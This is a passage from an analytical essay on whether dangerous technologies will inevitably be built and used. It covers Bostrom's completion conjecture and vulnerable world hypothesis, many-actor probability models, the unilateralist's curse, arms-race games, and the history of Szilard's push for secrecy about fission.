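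Even if engineers ought to build whatever they can, it doesn't follow that they will. Drivers ought to keep to the speed limit, and many don't. The prediction also requires that people believe in the duty, that they act on it, and that no stronger duty or desire stops them. These are claims about how people behave, and they don't depend on whether the duty is real. Engineers who falsely believed they had this duty would build just as much as if the belief were true. Permission to build supports the prediction even less, because people don't do most of the things they are permitted to do.

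A duty to do whatever one can is incoherent if taken literally. Aristotle's doctor can cure her patient and can poison him, so under that duty she ought to do both. The prediction that people will do whatever they can has the same problem. A state with a single warhead can dismantle it or fire it, but not both. Anyone who makes this prediction must therefore also say which of the possible actions people will choose, and it is hard to see how they could do that without mentioning what people want.

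The description of motive is more plausible, and Oppenheimer was in a good position to give it. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He told the hearing that the 1949 design made little technical sense, whereas the 1951 design was so sweet that there was no arguing with it. But he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to present his change of mind as a technical matter. The 1951 design may have won over the advisers, but President Truman had ordered work on the bomb to continue in January 1950, a year before anyone had that design and a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

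The attraction that Oppenheimer described can also be satisfied before anyone attacks a city, because a test shows the designer whether a clever idea works. Oppenheimer's remark is evidence about why people build weapons, and by his own account the argument about what to do with the bomb came separately.

Of the three readings, only the prediction could be tested by counting how many technical possibilities people acted on, as the political scientist Stephen Meyer did for nuclear weapons.

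### Obtaining every capability

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful prediction. It covers only the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, and only if research doesn't effectively cease, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build every possible gadget or type of warhead. It also has no date, so the wait could be ten years or ten thousand, and nobody can derive an annual risk from it.

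Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it and never do so, even though research in general continues. For example, suppose every government agreed to avoid one dangerous line of research permanently, and kept the agreement while the rest of science went on. If no other technology provided the same capability, the conjecture would be false. The conjecture therefore can't be used to argue that such an agreement must fail, because assuming the conjecture already means assuming that the agreement will fail.

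The conjecture is about obtaining capabilities, not using them, and it applies to protective capabilities as much as to dangerous ones. If it is possible to engineer a new plague and also possible to stop one quickly, the conjecture implies that people will eventually be able to do both. It doesn't imply which ability will come first, and many lives could depend on the order. This is one reason Bostrom has argued elsewhere for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

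Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, adds two qualifications. First, resources are finite, so a civilisation can't do everything its technology would allow. Second, technological completion gives a civilisation the ability to do things if it needs or wants to. This brings the conjecture close to Aristotle's view, because desire again has to turn the ability into an act. For example, a civilisation might be able to make a poison within a week but never choose to make it.

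In later work Bostrom pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and his best-known example is an imagined world with "easy nukes". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that this treats invention as essentially random. Engineers develop a technology step by step from others close to it, so he thinks researchers could map the possible technologies, identify the black balls in advance and avoid developing them. He compares the task to repairing a car. Unlike a driver who knows nothing about engines, a good mechanic has some idea which of thousands of parts has failed, because he carries a rough map of which parts do what and which tend to wear out.

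Ćirković concedes that nobody is close to having such a map of technology. He answers the objection that the task is too complex with a list of experts who wrongly declared something impossible, such as Auguste Comte, who thought that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. He therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. The list is less convincing because it leaves out experts who called something impossible and were right.

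The comparison with the mechanic also has a weakness, because he works on a machine somebody has already designed. Someone mapping nuclear technology in 1937 would probably have missed fission, since even the physicists who were causing it had not recognised it. Frisch and Peierls sketched the route to a bomb soon after fission was discovered, so mapping may work well once the basic discovery has been made. But they used their sketch to urge Britain to start building, and other people with a good map of dangerous technologies might also push for building them.

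The completion conjecture doesn't depend on invention being random, so even a perfect map would not refute it. If people used the map to delay a dangerous technology, they would gain time, but the conjecture could still be true. It would be false only if they permanently went without the capability. Ćirković doesn't promise that they would. He writes that a map may show where it is relatively safe to go, but can't guarantee that anyone will get there.

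### Whether knowledge is neutral

Scientists who work on dangerous subjects sometimes argue that knowledge is neutral and only its use is good or bad. The argument has some merit. The fact that a uranium nucleus can split underlies both nuclear power stations and warheads, and the physicists who learned it in January 1939 harmed nobody by learning it. If a rational capacity can be used to produce opposite results, then the blame for a bad outcome seems to belong to whoever chose it.

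Jonas accepted something like this for older capacities such as speech, which is good in itself even though liars misuse it. He denied that modern technology is neutral in the same way, because people can do harm with it even when they use it for its proper purpose. As a good use grows, its side effects grow too, and they may eventually outweigh the benefits. Lopes quotes Jonas's remark that the danger lies more in success than in failure. This is a good objection to the idea that only misuse does harm, but it doesn't address the claim that knowledge is harmless as long as nobody applies it.

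John Forge, an Australian philosopher who has written at length against weapons research, argues that a weapon designer can't justify his work by pointing only to the good purpose he had in mind. A weapon design is knowledge of how to make something whose purpose is to harm people. The designer may produce it for a government he trusts and a war he thinks just, but the design can outlast both. People he has never met can use it later for purposes he would hate, and he has no way to stop them. The Soviet copy of the Nagasaki bomb illustrates this lack of control.

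The later users still need uranium and factories, and they decide for themselves to attack, so they may carry most of the responsibility. But someone who leaves copies of a neighbour's key around town bears some of the blame for a burglary, even though the burglar chose to go in. The designer has a stronger defence, which is that somebody else would soon have produced the same design. If so, he only brought the danger forward, and his share of the blame may be smaller. He would have to show that the other designer existed, though, and weapon designers have often been wrong about how close their rivals were.

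Forge's argument rests only on the premise that other people can use the design later, not that they probably will. Suppose a designer's work adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. That means 1,000 more deaths on average, which is a great deal to answer for, even though the attack may remain very unlikely. Conversely, a physicist who discovers a general principle with no weapon in view may deserve no blame, even if somebody is almost certain to misuse it.

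Jonas's rule for decisions makes it easy to confuse responsibility with probability. He held that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give bad forecasts priority over good ones and treat a possible disaster as if it were certain. Šimek explains that the rule forbids a dangerous experiment however small the chance of disaster and however large the gain. The rule is hard to apply when every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ending humanity, because it then forbids them all. Since the rule is about how to act, someone could follow it while believing that the chance of disaster was one in a million. A warning based on it is therefore no evidence that the disaster is likely.

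## The argument from many actors and long periods

One argument that somebody will eventually use a dangerous technology rests almost entirely on arithmetic:

1. The know-how persists.
2. Many actors can apply it.
3. Each of them has some chance of using it in any given year.
4. These chances are independent of each other and do not fall over time.
5. So somebody is nearly certain to use it in the end.

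Let *n* be the number of actors, *q* the chance that any one of them uses the technology in a given year, and *t* the number of years. One actor gets through one year without using it with probability 1 − *q*. If the chances are independent, all *n* actors get through all *t* years with probability (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). The chance that at least one of them uses the technology is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

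If nine actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the technology in any year, then over 50 years *nt* is 450, and the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − 0.999^450, or about 36%. If there are instead 10,000 actors, each with a 1 in a million chance per year, the chance over 50 years is about 39%. Each of the 10,000 is a thousand times less likely to use the technology in any year than each of the nine, but there are more than a thousand times as many of them. Over 500 years, the chance in both cases is about 99%.

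The nine might be governments that already have a weapon, in which case *q* is only the chance that they use it. The 10,000 might be people who only know how to build one, and then *q* has to cover both building and use. Any single number for *q* in that second case combines a guess about whether they would build the weapon with a guess about whether they would use it.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2017) applied this kind of calculation to biotechnology. He assumed that people act independently, and concluded that biotechnology is a near-term threat to human civilisation even if one is optimistic about how people behave. He also calculated that, out of a large number of civilisations with the same median survival time, only one in 10^24 would be left after 80 times that period. He suggested that this might explain why nobody has seen signs of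 other civilisations, provided they all develop advanced biotechnology before spreading among the stars. It would also fit what the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, whatever it is that stops nearly all matter in the universe from giving rise to civilisations that spread.

The figure of one in 10^24 is less informative than it looks, because any constant risk gives the same result over 80 median periods, whatever its source. A civilisation facing a constant risk has an even chance of surviving each period, so its chance of surviving all 80 is the same as that of tossing 80 heads in a row, about one in 10^24. The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, but a civilisation that had survived the first ten periods would have had a long time to try to reduce it.

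### Easy nukes

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world in which *n* suddenly becomes enormous. He starts with a real event from 12 September 1933, when Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way.

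In the story, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret. Few other physicists will agree to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out. Szilard recruits Einstein. Suppose they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists who have lost their jobs guess at the reason, and some guess right. Employees let things slip, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries make the discovery themselves.

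The government could try to remove the materials instead. It can't do without metal, but after a few cities were destroyed it might ban glass and seize batteries. People would hide some of these materials, and nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would destroy many more cities. Police would raid homes and execute people on the spot for having banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins. The danger returns when the survivors relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

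The thought experiment removes the material barrier to building a bomb and leaves human motives unchanged. If Bostrom is right about what would follow, human decency has not been enough to protect cities from nuclear attack by individuals, and much of their protection has come from the difficulty of getting the material.

He uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks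 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes. They also can't reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives. Ordinary incentives such as money and power drive most of them, but a few, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

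For easy nukes to devastate civilisation, some people in the residual must be able to use them. Bostrom thinks some would be, because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city. If one person in ten million wanted to, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Many of them would not belong to the residual as he defines it. An extortionist, for example, wants money and does not want civilisation to end. But hundreds of people who each want to destroy one city, for different reasons, could still devastate civilisation together, even if hardly any of them wanted that.

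The ease of an attack and its size can make up for each other. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build and had a yield of only a few kilotons. If five such people could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, he thinks somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

### Whether such a technology exists

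In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on Bostrom's paper, Hanson doubts the common claim that guns, germs, planes, hacking and the like are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

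A reader replied under the post that thieves don't pay for the team that built the weapon. That is a fair point about Sandberg's measure, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Hanson's objection works well against people who say that destruction has been getting steadily easier, but less well against Bostrom, because easy nukes would be a sudden break with the past. A flat trend up to 1933 would have given no warning of them.

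In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) argues that we can't rule out a very easy and very destructive technology just because nobody and nothing has set one off by accident. Matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them. People who understand the physics use theory to decide where to look instead of searching at random, and this is how dangerous new weapons usually come about.

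Nielsen also describes a planet on which the hypothesis would be true but nobody would suspect it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have hardly ever seen one. Its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating, and magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once somebody had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could start a fire that would spread across the sands and consume everything in its way.

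The example shows that such a world is physically plausible, but not whether Earth is like it. Under the rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to obtain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but is now less sure. If the hypothesis is true, the argument from many actors can still apply to weapons like existing ones, but either the number of actors would stay fairly small or the damage from each would stay limited.

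### Mistakes by people who mean well

An actor can also do harm with a technology without meaning to. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, thinking that a few would do little harm and give him some hunting. Many other people could have done the same, and only one had to do it for rabbits to spread across the country.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model such cases in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of *N* people can take some action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has only an estimate of the action's value, equal to the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it is beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the earlier formula for a single round of decisions.

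Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. Most people will probably judge correctly, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic person. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty, which is the number of countries in one of the paper's examples about cooling the Earth with sulphate particles.

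The same thing can happen with the decision to publish know-how. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy was prolonging the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and his co-authors say it may be too soon to judge whether that was a mistake. A single publisher can raise *n* by informing every reader.

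The curse is weaker among people who know about it. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if they estimate it at above 1. People who follow this rule are more cautious in larger groups, so *q* falls as *n* rises, whereas the argument from many actors treats the two as unrelated. The three authors recommend such caution as a general principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly support the principle.

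Adding people can reduce the danger when they all have to agree. If five people each independently have a 10% chance of wanting to go ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%, but the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. The argument therefore applies best to technologies that one person or a small group can use alone. Governments can make a weapon safer by requiring several people's consent to use it, but they lose that protection if somebody else learns to build one alone.

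### Motive without skill

The number of dangerous actors depends on how many people have both the motive and the means. In the earlier example, 800 people would destroy a city if they could. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If skill is as common among the 800 as among everyone else, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, and the chance that at least one exists is about 8%. If skill is ten times rarer among the 800, that chance falls below 1%.

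Skill may well be rarer among them. Years of training give a person a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd, and someone consumed by hatred or delusion may find it hard to finish a long project or keep a team together. The cases Bostrom cites partly fit this. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. But they lacked the means to get weapons that could have killed on a far larger scale.

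But some of Aum's members were trained scientists, so the group had both the motive and much of the skill. Groups can also recruit or pay for skill that their leaders don't have. Two groups are too few to show how strong the tendency is, and nobody can count the people who had the motive and gave up before anyone heard of them.

The shortage of skill among the violent also offers less protection as a technology gets easier. Suppose a new tool gave the skill to one person in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and the skill was still ten times rarer among the 800. The expected number of skilled people among the 800 would be 0.8, and the chance of at least one would be about 55%. In the easy nukes story almost everybody has the means, so the shortage makes almost no difference.

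### Actors who would all hold back

The formula treats the actors' decisions as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no actor would ever use the technology, perhaps because they all find it abhorrent or because an unnoticed flaw makes it useless. Then the probability that anyone uses it can't exceed 50%, however many actors there are and however long they have.

In the earlier example, 10,000 actors each had an annual chance of 1 in a million. Suppose instead that the true figure is equally likely to be zero for all of them or 2 in a million for all of them, which keeps the first-year average the same. The chance of at least one use is then about 32% after 50 years, instead of 39%, and 50% after 500 years, instead of 99%. Uncertainty about a figure that all the actors share therefore makes little difference at first but a great deal over long periods.

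Differences between the actors have the opposite effect. Two actors with chances of 20% each give a total of 36%. If one has 10% and the other 30%, the total rises slightly, to 37%. But if there is an even chance that both have 0% and an even chance that both have 40%, the total falls to 32%. The average chance is 20% in all three cases. The effect of uncertainty about *q* therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is about which actors are dangerous or about whether any of them are.

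An even chance that nobody ever uses the technology is easier to believe for nine governments than for 10,000 individuals. Governments watch each other and may share a strong norm against use. The apocalyptic residual consists of the people whom such norms don't restrain, and a large enough group of individuals probably contains a few of them. A shared cause can also push actors towards use, as when a crisis frightens several governments at once. For a given average chance that each actor uses the technology, shared causes make it less likely that anybody does, but more likely that several do together.

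### Sooner or later

People who make the argument sometimes skip the formula and say that whatever can happen will happen sooner or later. This is a version of a very old idea that the historian Arthur Lovejoy, in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), named the principle of plenitude. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle accepted the principle. He gave what looks like a counterexample, a cloak that somebody could cut up but that wears out first. A warhead whose owners dismantle it before anyone fires it would be another.

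The research note *The probability of nuclear war, the philosophy of time* (1988) describes a modern relative of the principle, an argument its author heard from the economist Kenneth Boulding in 1972. Anyone who admits that a major nuclear war can't be completely ruled out has to give it some positive probability, however small, and that seems to commit them to the view that it will happen eventually.

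The step from "possible" to "inevitable" is a mistake, because the annual risk may fall quickly enough. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on be the annual risks, each conditional on no earlier use. The chance of getting through the first *t* years is:

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₜ).

If every annual risk is below 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the risks add up to infinity. For any risk *r*, 1 − *r* is at most e^(−*r*), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks must eventually drop below one half. From then on, 1 − *r* is at least e^(−2*r*), so the product of the later terms stays above some positive number. There are only finitely many earlier terms, and none is zero, so the whole product also stays above some positive number.

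*Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), by the political scientist Joseph Nye, quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is 1% this year, and that people reduce it each year to 80% of the previous year's level. The annual risks add up to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5%. The chance of a nuclear war ever happening is just under that, even though the annual risk never reaches zero.

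Now suppose that the risk is 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third, and in general 1%/*t* in year *t*. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so war is certain eventually. Yet the chance of war within 1,000 years is only about 7%, and it would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%.

| Annual risk, starting at 1% | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years | Total for all time |
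|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1%/*t* in year *t* | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| 80% of the previous year's | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Half of the previous year's | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The claim that use is certain eventually is therefore compatible with almost any level of danger over the next few centuries. Somebody deciding what to do now needs to know the total risk over a particular period.

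*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) works out the general case of Garwin's example. It assumes a starting yearly probability of war and a proportion by which it falls each year. If that proportion stays constant, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting point. If the risk doesn't fall, the eventual probability is 1. It is also 1 if the proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate. For example, suppose a 1% yearly risk falls by 20% in the first year, and each later percentage cut is a tenth smaller than the last (18%, then 16.2%, and so on). The risk keeps falling but levels off at about 0.12% a year. Because it never drops below that level, the probability that war has occurred approaches 1 over time.

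Nye and the political scientist Matthew Rendall reach opposite conclusions about the real world. Nye thinks the comparison with repeated coin tosses is misleading, because what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. The probability of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it higher in 1962. He concludes that the right choices can reduce the risk, that war isn't inevitable, and that people "can live moral lives" with a total risk like Garwin's.

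Dependence between years doesn't defeat the argument by itself. Each annual risk in the product is the chance of use given no earlier use, and it already reflects what usually happens in the years before. The product is therefore correct even if one year affects the next. Nye's objection requires that the lessons of each crisis keep lowering the risk. He also overstates the argument when he writes that a 1% chance in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. Eight thousand years contain 200 such periods, and 1 − 0.99^200 is about 87%.

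Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that nuclear war is coming unless something major changes. He compares it with murder. In a city with ten murders a year, people can be confident that there will be another within the decade, even though every murder is a human choice and the police can affect the number. He puts the annual risk of nuclear war closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. He accepts Nye's point that over 8,000 years people might solve the problem or move to other planets, but the record of the Cold War makes him doubt that they have nearly that long.

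Rendall claims that, if nothing major changes, any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable in the long run, and he cites Avenhaus and his colleagues in support. Their result supports this only if the risk doesn't keep falling by a constant proportion. Rendall's condition brings his claim closer to their result, since a lasting fall of that kind would surely be a major change.

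Garwin's schedule is very demanding. With 20% cuts every year, the annual risk would be about 1 in 8,700 after 20 years and about 1 in 7 million after 50. Nobody has described a set of policies that would do this, and a single bad decade could undo the progress. It is easier to imagine governments reducing the risk substantially and then failing to reduce it further, in which case Rendall would be right in the very long run. But if the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, the total over a century would still be only about 1%.

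Some analysts reject attempts to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, argues that there have been too few nuclear wars to calculate a frequency, and that nobody can decide between subjective guesses. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at one in 100. The commentary recommends studying the paths that could lead to war and closing them off.

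Martin Hellman, who has written on the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, replies in effect that even an estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude is useful. A failure rate of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, whereas at 1% a year the chance of failure would exceed one half within a lifetime. This seems right for policy, since the two figures call for very different responses. But the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy is a problem for anyone who claims certainty. To show that the yearly risks add up to infinity, one has to show that they will never fall towards zero fast enough to keep the sum finite, and an estimate of this year's risk cannot show that.

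### Snow's ten years

The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained in science and worked as a British civil servant, made this argument in 1960 in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He told scientists that they knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He said the motives didn't matter.

Snow then said governments had two choices. They could accept some risk and limit nuclear weapons, starting with an agreement to stop tests. Without an agreement, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would accelerate and other countries would join in. Within six years at most, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs, and within ten at most, some of those bombs would be going off. Snow called this a certainty. Nye writes that Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a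 mathematical certainty", but that phrase isn't in Snow's text. Snow predicted that bombs would go off, which could happen by accident without starting a war.

In the ten years after Snow's forecast, governments exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in tests, but none exploded by accident or in war. Snow could have replied that his conditions hadn't fully held. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all tests except underground ones. China tested a bomb in 1964, within his six years, but the several other states he expected did not follow, so his premise about the number of actors failed, at least in part.

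More actors would probably not have justified the forecast. Even if a dozen states had held bombs for the whole ten years, each would have needed a chance of nearly 4% a year of setting one off for the chance of at least one explosion to reach 99%. Snow gave no reason to think the chance was that high. His "statistical truth" doesn't specify a date, and he got from "some of them are going to blow up" to "within ten years" by tacitly assuming that *q*, each state's yearly chance, was large. If nine states had each had a 1 in 1,000 chance every year, the chance of an explosion within the decade would have been about 9%, so someone who accepted the argument with that value of *q* should have expected no explosion in that time.

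## Competition, restraint and the decision to build or use

Snow expected bombs to go off through accident, folly or madness. A sane and careful government may also build or use a terrible weapon because it fears a rival or expects to gain. The argument from many actors starts from an assumed yearly chance that each actor will use the weapon, but rivalry can raise that chance and agreements can lower it.

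### Pressure from rivals

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on why technology seems to follow long trends that nobody chose. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he attributed these trends to competition. To people who reject technological determinism and say that technology merely opens a door, he replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

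Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. Its neighbours then have to adopt the technology too, or they lose land, trade or people to that group. Eventually, most of the surviving groups have adopted the technology, even if nearly all of them disliked it. This can happen with little open war, because governments try to foresee defeat and avoid it.

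Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan fell far behind, though Dafoe's claim that it lost the technology is probably too strong, since some gunsmiths went on making matchlocks. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to open Japan to trade. He showed what his cannon could do and promised to come back the next year with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

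Competition did end Japan's choice, but only after two centuries, partly because the sea made Japan hard to invade. Perry got what he wanted mainly by making threats. Under Dafoe's mechanism, a state gains from having a power that its rivals must take into account, which is a better reason to expect states to build and deploy weapons than to fire them. The mechanism also favours only technologies that bring an advantage, since an expensive weapon that won nothing would weaken whoever adopted it.

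Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its housing around fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said that politicians can still push through reforms by warning that an adversary is getting ahead. Such warnings can work even when they are mistaken. Some scholars complain that people who call a technology inevitable discourage others from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that reformers need a realistic idea of where they will meet resistance, or they will waste their effort.

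### A game with two builders

A simple game shows how two cautious states can end up with a weapon that both would rather nobody had. States A and B both know how to build it, and each decides whether to do so without knowing the other's decision. Higher numbers mean a better outcome for that state.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
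| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even if A is certain that B will refrain, A still gains by building.

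The payoff for building alone might be 2 instead of 4, perhaps because allies would abandon a state that built the weapon or because the weapon would be of little use to it. If B refrains, A now gets 3 by refraining and 2 by building. If B builds, A still does better by building. This is an assurance game, which has two stable outcomes, one in which both states refrain and one in which both build.

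In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B refrains. A can expect 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from building. Refraining is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, or when *p* is above one half. *p* is close to 1 when inspectors can confirm that B has built nothing, or when B has a long record of keeping its promises.

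Inspection can help even with the original payoffs if it lets a state respond quickly. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and the rivalry lasts ten years. If A builds secretly and keeps its lead for *k* years before B catches up, A gets 4 in each of those years and 1 in each remaining year, for a total of 3*k* + 10. Under mutual restraint it would get 30. A does better by building only if its lead lasts more than six years and eight months. With a lead of four years, about what the United States had over the Soviet Union, A would get 22.

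This assumes that B would have refrained if A had, and that A can't use its lead to stop B from ever catching up. A government that thought it could do that might value the lead at far more than 4 a year.

### When using the weapon pays

In the easy nukes story, the danger comes from rare people with terrible motives. Bostrom also describes a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the motives can be ordinary. In this scenario, at some level of technology, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. A handful of actors able to launch a nuclear attack would be little cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to, but they would be alarming if a normal government in their position would attack.

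His main example is a safe first strike. Suppose that whichever side attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and survive almost unharmed. Each side then has a reason to attack even if it wants nothing from the other, because waiting risks destruction. Each side also knows that the other has this reason, which makes waiting look even riskier.

Many nuclear strategists believe the two superpowers had escaped this situation by the mid-1960s, once each had weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. Missiles on submarines helped most, because an attacker was very unlikely to find all the submarines at once. They lowered the game's payoff for striking alone. Earlier American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

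Bostrom points out that nuclear technology could have been more dangerous. Submarines might have been easy to track, and one nuclear explosion might have wrecked other warheads over a much wider area. If launches had also been very hard to detect, neither side could have fired back before the missiles landed. The same governments would then have been more likely to use their bombs, even though the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them were unchanged. We therefore can't tell much about how tempting a weapon will be to use from how hard it is to build.

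In another of Bostrom's examples, testing a bomb could cause a catastrophe even if nobody used it in war. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life, and only ten more years of study could have settled the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

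### From fission to Hiroshima

Szilard tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before almost anyone else believed one was possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the form he then had in mind.

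After the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard raised the possibility of a chain reaction with Enrico Fermi in New York. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

A chain reaction needs each fission to release enough neutrons to cause another. On 2 February 1939 Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that such a reaction might lead to bombs, and told him to expect a cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work and said nothing about secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

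By mid-March the Columbia physicists had also found that fission releases neutrons. They mailed their papers to the journal the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He said that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his work without sharing theirs.

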